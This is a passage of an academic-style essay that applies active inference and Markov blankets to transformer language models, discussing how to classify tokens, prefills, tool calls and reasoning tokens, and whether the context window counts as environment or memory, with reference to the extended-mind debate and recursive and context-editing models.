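The independence determines where information about the current conversation can come from. If the model's output seems to reflect information about this particular user, that information must come from the tokens in the context and the general patterns stored in the weights, apart from leaks through batching and leftover activations. The independence isn't evidence that the model infers anything, has beliefs or forms an interesting kind of unit.

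### Four ways to divide the system

The proof mentions context, weights, activations and the outside, but does not settle which of them are internal, sensory, active or external. Active inference leaves much of this to the modeller. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (Da Costa, Seth and colleagues, 2024) applies one scheme to a whole brain, a single brain region or even one neuron, "depending on the level of description". *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) allows the sensory or the active class to be empty. It also notes that modellers usually draw the boundary around the brain, so the position of a person's own arm counts as external.

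The simplest of at least four ways to divide a transformer from its environment treats the tokens as the blanket, with activations on one side and users and tools on the other. Another treats the context as internal, like memory, so the boundary is only the token currently entering or leaving. A third treats the stored context as external, like a notebook. The boundary then consists of reading, when the program feeds the context into the first layer, and writing, when the program samples a token.

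The fourth division, from *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), applies at the scale of training. The weights are internal, the training text is sensory, and the model's outputs are active. People put those outputs on web pages or act on the model's advice, and some of the results end up in the text that trains a later model. In the table, the weights stay fixed except in the last column.

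| | Tokens as blanket | Context as internal | Context as external | Training scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | activations | activations and context | activations | weights |
| Sensory | received tokens | the token now arriving | the context as read | training text |
| Active | emitted tokens | the token now leaving | the token being written | outputs |
| External | users, tools and the world | users, tools and the world | these and the stored context | the world, including users |
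| Permitted influences | respected | respected | respected | broken by prompts |
| Steady state | none during a conversation | none during a conversation | none during a conversation | none |
| Independence given the boundary at one moment | fails (up to 3 bits with the codes) | fails (up to 3 bits with the codes) | holds | fails |
| An outsider's edit of the transcript | alters an active state: forbidden | alters an internal state: forbidden | alters an external state: allowed | reaches the weights only as later training text: allowed |

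### Influences and prompts

In an undisturbed conversation, the first three divisions involve only the permitted influences. A user affects the activations only by supplying tokens, and the activations affect the user only through the tokens the model emits. If the context counts as external, the path is longer but still permitted. The activations lead to a sampled token, the token enters the stored context, and the program reads the context back in. Some sampling programs also lower the probability of words that already appear in the context. That would be a direct influence of an external state on an active one, unless the sampler's inspection of the context counts as part of reading.

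The training-scale division has a more serious problem. A model's output depends on the prompt as well as the weights. The prompt comes from a user, who is external, and it affects the output without passing through the training text. So an external state directly influences an active one, as when a gust of wind moves an arm. Counting prompts as sensory would remove the violation, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a deployed model's output as becoming part of its own "sensory" state. But most prompts never alter the weights, so many sensory states would then have no effect on the internal ones. The activations, which the prompts do affect, would also need a place in the division.

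The loop between outputs and training text also varies by stage. While a base model learns to predict existing text, it emits nothing, so it has no active states. In reinforcement learning the loop is tight, because the model's output leads to a reward that changes its weights. The reward is usually a number, so it has to count as sensory alongside the text. After release the loop is slow, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, the effects of a deployed model's actions mostly don't feed back into the next base model's training. They add that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. Otherwise, one system acts and a different system perceives the result.

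### The steady state of a text generator

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, describe a model that writes by itself as a Markov chain that moves from one context to the next. A context shorter than the window always grows by one token, so the chain can never return to it. Contexts can recur only once the window is full and each new token pushes out the oldest. From then on the chain approaches a steady state, which Zekri and colleagues prove is unique.

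They illustrate this with a toy model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. Of its 14 possible contexts, the six shorter than the window can't recur. The model reached its steady state in 300 steps at a temperature of 1, and in 30 steps at a temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities. At 0.2, it had not reached its steady state after a million steps.

A conversation that ends before the window is full never reaches the stage where a steady state is possible. Even after that stage, the general guarantee is weak. For a window of *K* tokens, Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the steady state after *n* steps by

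$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. For illustration they set ε to one in a million. At that value, the bound falls below 0.01 only after about 2.3 million windows' worth of text. A real model's ε must be far smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of just two tokens already has 2.5 billion possible contents, and the least likely of them cannot have a probability above one in 2.5 billion. The actual approach may be much quicker than the bound, but nothing guarantees that it happens within any conversation.

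The steady state would also help little in studying how a model perceives its user. It does not depend on the prompt, so the door code loses its influence long before the model reaches that state. The walk also describes a model writing alone, but a user or search engine that keeps adding tokens changes the walk.

How much the missing steady state matters depends on the division. If the tokens are the blanket, independence holds given the full record, with or without a steady state. It also holds given the full record if the context counts as internal, although the system then contains a copy of its own boundary's history, and the current boundary, the token "OK", leaves up to 3 bits unexplained. If the context counts as external, the model reads all of it at each step, and what it reads at that moment determines its activations. This is therefore the only one of the four divisions with a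 same-moment blanket, again with the weights fixed.

At the scale of training, the weights are a function of the training text, their random starting values and the training procedure, so a history blanket exists there too, just as trivially. But the text currently being processed is a tiny part of what shaped the weights. Training also has no steady state, since the weights change systematically and then stop changing.

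Even a same-moment blanket may not be enough for the rest of the theory. In a footnote, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues restrict the straightforward form of the free-energy principle to systems whose active states and internal states each outnumber their sensory states. A transformer has plenty of internal states in its activations, but if we count the context as external, the model reads up to the whole window at each step and writes only one token, so it has far too few active states.

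### An outsider's edit

Adding an arrow to a graph can destroy an independence that the graph guarantees, but removing one can't. An outsider who edits the transcript adds an arrow. For example, a user might change "jacket" to "swimsuit" in the model's reply "Wear a warm jacket" before letting the model continue. Edits to the transcript are common. Software that runs agents often deletes or summarises old parts of the context to make room.

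Chatzi and colleagues treat such a replacement as an intervention, which sets a variable by hand instead of letting the usual process determine it. In their example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and runs the model again. With new random draws, the model might then thank the user for asking, while with the original draws it explains that purple is the colour of lavender. In both cases, the model generates the text after "purple" from the edited context.

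The activations therefore remain a function of the context and the weights after an edit, provided that the program recomputes them from the changed word onwards. However, the edit can break the classification into four kinds of state. This problem doesn't arise if the context is external, because the user has changed part of the outside world and the model receives the change as input. On the training scale, the edit can affect the weights only if the edited chat later becomes training text, in which case it is sensory input.

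If the context is internal, the user has bypassed the boundary and changed an internal state directly. The history blanket, which is the record of tokens that arrived and departed, fails too. Suppose the user tossed a coin to choose between "swimsuit" and "kilt". The activations now share up to 1 bit of information with the coin, and the record does not contain that information.

With the tokens as the blanket, "jacket" was an active state, which no external state may directly influence. Counting "swimsuit" as a token that the model received would save the division, but a token's class would then depend on who wrote it. The context may not record that, since "swimsuit" still appears in the model's own turn. Suppose the model would have sampled "swimsuit" one time in ten thousand. The word would be an action if the model sampled it and a sensation if the user typed it in, even though the context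 and the activations would be the same in both cases.

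## Emitted tokens as actions, received tokens as sensations

Calling a sampled "swimsuit" an action assumes that writing text is a way of acting. Kulveit and colleagues wrote *Predictive Minds* to dispute the view, held by many people, that language models are passive because they wait for a prompt and then predict what comes next. They classify a model's outputs as active states because they claim its predictions affect the world: "every token generated in conversation with users is a micro-action."

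### From text to the world and back

Kulveit and colleagues list four routes by which a model's output affects the world: it appears on web pages, people follow its advice, other software takes it as input, and people pick up ideas from it and go on thinking in those terms. None of these routes requires a tangible body. Following an argument by McGregor, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe, and they claim only the second for language models.

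These routes are only half of a loop, because the effects must also return to the model as training text. In 2023, when a new generation of models appeared about once a year, that return was slow and mostly missing. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post from that year based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, describes the loop as "open, not closed".

In the post's hypothetical example of a closed loop, a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then become training text for the next model. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, that computation predicts the training text well, so training strengthens it. The prediction error falls partly because the text has become more like the model's output. According to the post, this doesn't require the model to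 want anything.

Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten in three ways: through model outputs in the next model's training text, fine-tuning on users' conversations, and continuous learning during use. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit said that models from other companies often called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because so much of the text about language models concerns ChatGPT. He offered this as a sign that text about earlier models was already shaping later ones. It is evidence that outputs reach training text, but only weak evidence of a loop, because a model from another company that learns from ChatGPT's conversations is perceiving another model's actions. Its confusion about its name suggests that it can't distinguish those actions from its own.

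### The charge of passivity

Some of the firmest opposition comes from within active inference. Giovanni Pezzulo wrote a textbook on the theory with Friston and Thomas Parr. He and his colleagues argue that generative AI and living things acquire their models of the world in fundamentally different ways. In their account, an organism learns by acting for a purpose and predicting what will follow, so its knowledge is grounded in its own sensing and moving, and some outcomes matter to it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference is less fundamental than Pezzulo's group assumes and may mostly disappear as the loop between action and observation tightens.

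Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) restate the charge in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, calling training "passive" when other people select and curate the data instead of the learner gathering them. By this definition, a model can have large effects on the world and still have learned passively. A base model never chose which sentence to read next, whereas an animal makes such choices all the time. *Shared worlds, shared minds* notes that even at the fastest timescale, an action such as an eye movement typically comes before each sensation.

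Pezzulo and colleagues also object to the order in which current systems learn. Their example is a robot that hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". People handle objects before they learn the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something they already know. Developers of such robots, however, often start with a language model and add vision and movement later. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related argument that human authors have their own contact with the world and write about it systematically, so a model trained on their writing inherits the structure without forming any connections of its own.

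The four routes refute the claim that a model's outputs do nothing, but they don't affect these arguments, which concern how the model learned. The two camps partly agree about that learning. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the path from action back to learning was mostly missing. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that a more interactive stage can follow the passive one, though it is typically much shorter. They also admit that nobody knows whether mostly passive training will reach a limit, and that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some domains, such as space. The two camps still disagree about whether a short period of acting, late in training, can do for a model what acting from birth does for an animal.

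### Two loops

Filan raised a simpler objection with Kulveit. In ordinary use, a model reads back each token it has just written, so it acts and then perceives what it did. Filan asked why this doesn't already close the loop.

Kulveit replied that in a sense the loop is closed. It closes while the model is running, but by default it has no effect on how developers update the model, rather like a short-term memory that never gets stored. Filan is treating the activations as the internal state that the loop returns to, while Kulveit is treating the weights as that state. Both descriptions are accurate, so calling the loop open or closed is incomplete without specifying which state is meant.

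In active inference's terms, the argument for a closed loop at runtime is that the model observes the context window and acts by writing to it, and the environment is whatever else writes there, such as a user. The difficulty is that a model changes its observations directly, whereas an animal usually has to change the world first, as a cold person does by putting on a coat. A model that writes "jacket" changes what it reads next even if nothing else changes, as if the cold person could set their skin receptors to "warm".

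If a model outputs the question "Will you be walking or driving?", the user's answer is an observation that this question prompted but could not determine. A conversation with even the simplest chatbot therefore contains both a short loop, which never leaves the context, and a longer one that passes through another person.

Kulveit also guesses that a system trained only on perception will struggle to form good models of cause and effect, and that this is hard to repair at the end of training. The paper illustrates the problem with a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras. The person can find out which figure on the screens is them by waving a hand. Filan answered that they could also look for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that such clues help, but thought them slower and less reliable than waving. A model can use similar clues.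 If its training text contains many conversations with language models, it may infer during a conversation that it is probably a language model.

### What tools have changed

By 2025, many systems could complete the longer loop without a person's reply. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language models as agents, covers systems that repeatedly observe their environment, make decisions and act, using planning, memory and tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main link between a model's internal reasoning and its actions in the external world, with examples ranging from a calculator to a complete desktop environment. An agent can change a program, run the tests and, within seconds, read an error message that the model did not write.

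The textbook treats retrieval, such as a search, as a tool that mainly adds to a model's knowledge, while tools in general can also let the model manipulate its environment. In active inference, both uses are actions. Searching is like moving the eyes to see better, and sending an e-mail is like moving an object by hand.

Tools also let an agent adjust its actions at runtime without learning. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) warns that models trained only on text may suggest actions that the environment does not allow, such as opening a door that does not exist. An agent with tools can try the door, read the error and change its plan. However, its weights do not change, so in a new conversation it may look for the same door again unless the software saved a note or the developers trained the model on what happened.

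Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools does close a loop through the weights, because the model's actions affect the data used to update them. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues already counted such training environments, along with access to web search, as a minimal version of the closed loop, but they still wanted feedback from what a model does after its release. Pezzulo's objection to the order of learning also still applies, since such a model first learns from a vast amount of text that other people chose.

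### One token, two roles

In the runtime loop, an emitted token such as "jacket" is an active state when the program samples it and a sensory state when the model reads it back as part of the context. But active inference is supposed to put every state in exactly one class.

A language model's actions are hard to separate from its sensations because the same occurrence of a word is both an output and an input, not because outputs and inputs share a vocabulary. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) explains that a system whose inputs and outputs use different sets of symbols can always be rewritten with a common set, by fitting both into the larger one. An animal described this way would still have separate sensations and actions.

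Time indices remove the contradiction. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) gives every sensory and active state a time and uses a history blanket. Write α<sub>*t*</sub> for the active state at step *t* and σ<sub>*t*+1</sub> for the sensory state at the next step. If the model writes "jacket" at step *t* and nobody interferes, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\alpha_t=\text{“jacket”}.$$

These are two variables with the same value, and each belongs to one class. The influence between them is also legitimate, since the table of permitted influences lets active states affect sensory ones directly. For an animal the corresponding equation would be

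$$\sigma_{t+1}=h(\alpha_t,\eta_t),$$

where η<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the outside world and *h* describes how the world responds. How warm the skin feels depends on putting on the coat, but also on the wind. In the equation for the token, η<sub>*t*</sub> is missing.

When the model reads "jacket", it perceives at least the result of the random draw. The earlier activations gave "jacket" a probability of 0.25 but could not determine whether the program would draw it, so reading the word back supplies −log<sub>2</sub> 0.25 = 2 bits that those activations did not contain. If the program always picked the most probable token, the activations would already fix the choice, and reading it back would supply no new information.

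The interpretation of those 2 bits depends on whether the sampler belongs to the system or to the environment. If it belongs to the system, the 2 bits are information about the model's own last action. If it belongs to the environment, the model's output is the list of probabilities, and the word "jacket" is an outside event, like the roll of a die. The time-indexed equations are compatible with either reading.

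The first reading resembles a category in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), which calls a system "strange" if its active states influence its internal states only through its sensory states. Such a system has to infer its own actions from what it senses, so its belief about an action is distinct from the action itself. If we count the sampler as part of the system, a transformer has this arrangement of influences, because a sampled token reaches the activations only when the program feeds it back in. But the definition also requires the internal states to encode beliefs about the actions. The model doesn't need to infer which token it emitted, because the token comes back undistorted, though it may need to infer who wrote it.

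One of their simulations shows how a second sensory channel could help with that. A simulated agent moves its arm so that its finger traces something like handwriting, a series of *j*s and *a*s. In a second run, the agent receives the same visual input without the sensations from its joints, as if it were watching somebody else write. One of its internal states responds to downward strokes in both runs, with a slight delay. The agent thus uses some of the same machinery for writing and for watching, but it feels its arm move only when it writes. A language model has no such second channel.

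The efference copy, an internal copy of a motor command, also helps animals. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, this copy, or a prediction derived from it, goes to the sensory systems, which can then cancel the predictable effects of the animal's own movement. The closest equivalent in a transcript is the role marker that opens the model's turn, but that marker stays in place when an outsider edits the turn. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model's position with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people believe that an outside force causes their own movements.

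In the interview with Filan, Kulveit suggested that perception and action need not differ deep inside a system, only at its boundary. He imagined muscles that cannot contract and only signal their position, as any other sense organ would. If they also contracted slightly whenever their position differed from the brain's prediction, say from 0.6 towards 0.75, they would begin to act, while most of the brain's machinery would stay the same. This fits a transformer well, since it processes all tokens with the same weights. However, a muscle can fall short of the prediction and signal 0.6 when the brain predicted 0.75. A sampled token never falls short in this way, because if the program draws "jacket", the model receives exactly that word.

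### Five test cases

Most tokens in a conversation are easy to label by who wrote them. The harder cases require two conditions from the table of permitted influences. No external state may directly influence an active state, and no internal state may directly influence a sensory one. The table below applies these conditions to five kinds of token, assuming that the tokens form the blanket and the sampler is part of the system.

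| | Could different activations have changed it? | Could an outsider have changed it directly? | Who or what receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | yes | no | the software, then the model |
| The only token a grammar allows | no | yes, by changing the grammar | the software or the user, and the model |
| Prefill | no | yes | the model, and often the user |
| Private reasoning token | yes | no | only the model |
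| Stop token | yes | no | the software, and the model if the conversation continues |

A tool call, such as a request for a weather forecast, is the clearest example of an action. In a twelve-token request, the first eleven tokens have no effect beyond the context, and if the twelfth is wrong, the software may return an error instead of a forecast. Each token is an active state, but only the complete request counts as consulting the forecast. The software may also alter a request before carrying it out, for instance to remove a private address, but the transcript still contains the version the model wrote.

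Developers often need output in a strict format. They can enforce it with a grammar constraint, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the forecast request has a units field that accepts only "C" or "F", and the model gives these probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the other 0.6 spread over forbidden tokens. After rescaling, "C" has a probability of 0.75 and "F" has 0.25. Both the activations and the person who wrote the grammar influenced this result. If that person is external, the token meets neither the condition for an active state nor the one for a sensory state.

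One solution is to treat the grammar as a fixed part of the system, like the weights, which makes the token an active state. This works if the developer wrote the grammar before the conversation and doesn't change it, but not if a user can change it halfway through. When the grammar allows only one token, such as a closing bracket, the activations don't influence which token is emitted. If the grammar is external, that bracket is a sensory state, even though it was sampled the same way as the words around it.

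A developer might prefill the start of the model's reply with an opening bracket, so that the model continues in a format a program can read. The model's activations played no part in producing the bracket, so it is sensory. Unlike the change from "jacket" to "swimsuit", a prefill at the start of a reply replaces nothing the model had written, so it does not violate the ban on outsiders altering active states. But the model may have no sign of where the bracket came from. If the model had sampled the same bracket itself, or a grammar had forced it, the context and the next activations would be the same. Experiments would have to show whether models can nevertheless recognise a prefill, for example because it is a word they would hardly ever choose.

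Private reasoning tokens are hard to label because they have so little effect on the outside. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose the software hides these steps from the user and later deletes them. A token in these steps meets the condition for an active state, since the activations shape it and nothing outside the model directly affects it. But it also fits the description of an internal state, because it influences only later activations and output. The table of permitted influences doesn't settle which label is right, as it lists the influences a division allows, not those that must exist. Calling the token internal is more natural, much as silently rehearsing a sentence doesn't count as speaking. If the company then runs a program that scans the reasoning and blocks some replies, such a token has a direct effect outside and becomes an active state, even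 though the model's computation hasn't changed.

Users usually don't see the stop token, but it has a larger immediate effect than most words because it ends the model's turn, much as a speaker falls silent to listen. A stop token that the model samples is active. It may never also become sensory, because the software has no reason to feed it back to the model until the user replies, and the user may close the chat instead. The software can also end a reply itself when the reply reaches a maximum length. If it then inserts the end marker before the user's next message, that marker is sensory.

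## Whether the context window belongs to the environment

Once a token enters the context, it stays there, and the program feeds it back to the model at every later step. Who wrote the token determines whether it was a sensation or an action when it entered, but not what role the stored text has afterwards. The text could be part of the model's environment, a sensory surface or the model's own working state. In an undisturbed conversation, each of these ways of drawing the boundary has at least a history blanket, so the choice between them depends on what the context does for the model.

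### Three readings

One argument for counting the context window as part of the environment is that its text is stored outside the model. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether AI systems keep a stable identity, notes that the software must send the whole conversation again with each call. Between calls, the conversation is ordinary text on a server. The user and the company can add to it, and anyone with access can change "jacket" to "swimsuit". The change affects the model only when the software sends it the new version. A street sign is similar, since other people can repaint it and it influences passers-by only when they read it.

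A transformer's only input during generation is its context, whereas a person can look away from a sign. This is the best argument for treating the context as a sensory surface and the environment as whatever outside the model adds text to it, such as users and search engines. Light from outside constantly changes the retina, but we don't count the retina as part of the landscape. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) gives this reading some support. It calls the standard context window a "passive, read-only buffer", whose contents a model can consume but has no explicit means of selecting or transforming. However, a context may hold thousands of old tokens, many of them written by the model itself, while a retina doesn't store past images.

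The earlier tokens in the context are the reason for treating it as working state. Suppose a user asks for the total price of a coat, a hat and a pair of gloves, and the model has written that the coat and hat together cost 140 euros. Since the weights stay fixed and the program can recompute the activations, it only has to keep the text from one step to the next. Deleting the text would remove both the task and the subtotal, but if someone restored it, even on another server, the model could continue the sum.

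Engineers often describe the context window as working memory. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as the working memory available during generation. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, rejects the comparison with human working memory, which involves attentional gating, rehearsal and separate subsystems for different senses that a transformer lacks. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, fully concede this difference and use "working memory" only for a role in the system, which is enough for the argument about the sum.

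In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that chatbot users are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, the transcript helps determine which entity someone is talking to. That doesn't by itself make the transcript part of that entity, just as an address can identify a person without being part of them.

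### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Its main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

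This rests on a principle of parity, which holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Clark and Chalmers illustrate the principle with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Turning a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the rotation takes about a second.

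Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person reads. They list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, the information in it is directly available, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed that information in the past. They regard the fourth as debatable. If Otto had looked up the museum once in a guidebook, they would be much less willing to say he had believed the address all along.

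A chat transcript has the first two features to a higher degree than the notebook, because the program gives the model all of it at every step. Endorsement is less certain, since a model may contradict a user's claim or correct a mistake in its own arithmetic a few lines later. The features also suggest different answers for different parts of the transcript. A subtotal that the model has just written resembles an entry in Otto's notebook, while a web page pasted in by a search tool is more like the guidebook.

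The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the argument: that processing outside the brain can be part of a mind, and that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. The working-state reading requires only something like the first claim, because the transcript can be part of how a model works out a total even if the model has no beliefs.

### Five kinds of store

Four properties of a store help determine whether it belongs to the environment: who can write to it, whether reading it can fail, how long its contents last, and whether the system depends on it at every step. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies memory by a similar list: storage location, persistence, write path and access method. The table applies the four properties to five cases.

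| | Who can write to it? | Can reading fail? | How long does it last? | Does every step depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's notepad | the person and anyone who picks it up | yes, if the person doesn't look or can't read the writing | until someone throws it away | no |
| Otto's notebook | Otto and anyone who gets hold of it | yes, for example in the dark | as long as Otto keeps it | no, but he rarely acts without it |
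| Chat transcript | the model, the user, tools and the company | the program always supplies it, but the model may use it badly | until the window is full or someone deletes the chat | yes |
| Agent's notes file | the agent, other software and people | yes, if the agent doesn't open it or a search misses the entry | often across conversations | no |
| Automatically summarised context | a model writes the summary; users and tools add new text | the program supplies the summary, but omitted details are missing | until the next summary | yes |

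The transcript resembles an environment because outsiders write to it, but it also resembles working state because every step depends on it. How the model reads the transcript is the hardest property to classify. The program always delivers the transcript, but Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe how performance falls as prompts get longer, even within the window. This is more like Inga failing to recall a street name than Otto leaving his notebook at home, so it is little evidence that the transcript lies outside the model.

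A notes file can fail the way Otto's notebook does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes such stores from weights and context, because the product has to put their contents back into the prompt before the model can use them. Khan and Lipizzi tested four models on a task that required five facts, with a context window too small to retain them. Without a store or an instruction to keep repeating the facts, the models recalled none. With a searchable store, they recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8, and every fact they missed was in the store. The models had saved up to 17 items but searched them only once per run, and the search returned at most eight.

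Khan and Lipizzi conclude that fast access allows a store to serve as working memory, but that it does so only if the surrounding program makes the agent consult it. In another of their experiments, a program checked a store before each action to avoid repeating itself. With a fixed time limit, it let through none of 12 redundant actions when the store answered almost instantly, and 7.2 on average when each lookup took 110 milliseconds. Because the limit was too short for even one 110-millisecond lookup, the experiment shows what happens when memory is unavailable, but not how slow a memory must be to count as external.

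Automatic summaries are the best support for the working-state reading. When the context is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the older text and then removes the original. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested this with a 32,000-token limit and inputs up to 24 times that long. The summaries sometimes lost or invented details that the model needed. If a summary gets one digit of a door code wrong, the error is more like a false memory than a misprinted sign. Otto could check a doubtful address against a street sign, but the model can check the code only if the software saved the original or the model asks the user.

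Yet something can function as memory and still be part of the environment. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, prove that certain observations can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In their experiments, agents that could see paths through space, which are outside the agent, needed less memory to learn to perform well. Showing that the context works as memory therefore doesn't show that it is inside the model. Whether it is inside depends on what we mean by "the model". If we mean the weights and one pass of computation, the context is an input from outside. If we mean the process that adds up the prices over many steps, leaving out the context removes what connects those steps.

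### Which objections carry over

Most objections to the extended mind rest on a proposed difference between Otto and Inga that would keep the notebook out of Otto's mind. One objection is that a notebook is too easy to take away, whereas real thinking is what a person can do anywhere. Clark and Chalmers answer that a resource only needs to be reliably available, and that brains also lose abilities temporarily, for example during sleep. The objection hardly applies to a transcript, because a transformer can't produce a reply without some context. It applies better to a notes file, which an agent can work without.

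Another objection is that Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga has more direct access to her memory. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook is outside his mind, which is the point in dispute. A transformer doesn't have these two kinds of access to the current conversation. The subtotal it wrote and the prices the user typed enter through the same first layer, and cached activations don't provide a separate route because they are normally determined by the tokens already read. This weakens the objection, but also the comparison with Otto, because the parity argument relies on Inga's memory as an undisputed case of internal memory, and a transformer has no undisputed internal memory of the current conversation.

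Tampering is a bigger problem for a context than for a notebook. Clark and Chalmers point out that the possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. But other people rarely write in Otto's notebook, whereas users and tools write in a model's context all the time. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted, and the same question arises in every conversation that uses a prefill.

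Adams and Aizawa object that no degree of coupling can show that something is part of a thought process rather than just feeding into it. Khan and Lipizzi discuss this objection but don't claim to refute it. They address readers who already accept that roles are what matter, and say only that a fast store can fill the same role as a context window. The objection applies equally to the context. A transformer depends on its context at every step, but this doesn't show that the context is part of the transformer, just as a diver's dependence on an air tank doesn't make the tank part of the diver's body.

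Critics also argue that marks on paper have meaning only because people interpret them, while brain states have meaning of their own. The same argument applies to the text in a context window. But it distinguishes the context from the model's activations only if the activations have meaning of their own, which is at least as controversial.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, raise a newer objection about what starts the process. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy, using a database of 58 of his publications, almost a million words. When a user asks a question, an app finds the most similar passages and puts them into the prompt for a GPT model. Otto decides to open his notebook, but this model never decides to search the database. The app starts and ends the process, so one could equally call the model an extension of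 the app. The paper attributes this view to its lead author and notes that the co-authors don't all agree on how much the point matters.

Smart and colleagues think that systems in which the model requests a search may escape the objection that the model doesn't control retrieval. The objection also applies to an ordinary transcript, because the surrounding program feeds it to the model at each step. But we don't count Inga's memory as external when an address comes to mind without her trying to recall it. Control over retrieval helps us decide whether an outside resource has become part of a system, so we can't use it to decide whether the context was outside to begin with.

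They also consider whether a database is redundant if the model learned the same facts in training. They see little difficulty as long as the retrieved text influences the answer. But in an experiment with encyclopedia entries, Mainen found that the model's familiarity with the content competed with the lookup procedure and sometimes led the model to bypass the index. He concludes that an external store extends a system only when the system consults it.

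### Putting the prompt outside

Zhang and colleagues built a system, called a Recursive Language Model, that treats the user's prompt as part of the environment. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of feeding it directly into the transformer, and gives the model only a short description, such as the prompt's length and first few words. The model then writes code to search the variable or cut it into pieces, and the code can call a language model on any piece. After each round, the software adds the code and a short excerpt of its output to the model's context. The process ends when the model has stored a final answer.

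They tested this with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls that each handle a piece. The table gives scores out of 100 on four tasks: answering questions about code, answering questions from 1,000 documents, labelling and counting entries, and comparing pairs of entries.

| | Code | Documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
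| GPT-5 reading the prompt directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising when the window fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| A coding agent with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive Language Model without calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive Language Model with calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the document task because the prompts didn't fit in its window. A coding agent that kept the prompt in a file did slightly better on this task than the recursive system, so moving the text out of the window may account for most of the recursive system's gain. On the pairs task, GPT-5 scored almost zero when it read the prompts directly, even though they fit easily in its window. A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), keeps the prompt as an external variable but no longer requires the model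 to call itself.

These results show that treating a prompt as environment can be useful, but not that an ordinary context is environment. Zhang and colleagues gave the prompt two properties it normally lacks: the model can fail to look at a passage, and most steps don't depend on most of the text. The model also keeps an ordinary context containing its code and excerpts of the output. Zhang and colleagues mention that one could also move this history into a variable, but the transformer would still need some text as input to compute its next query.

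### Models that edit their own context

A Context Language Model, the system that Shao and colleagues built, can edit the text it is about to read. A standard model only adds to its context, whereas this one can replace it:

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\circ f(C_t)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad C_{t+1}=f(C_t).$$

Here *t* counts turns, and *f* is the model's output. The software copies the context into a file, which the model can edit with the same commands it uses on any other file. Changes take effect in the context at the next turn. In one run, the model kept a scoreboard of the other agents it was directing and edited it 163 times, while its context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. In another, it added a role called "notes" to the usual user and assistant roles and used it for its own records.

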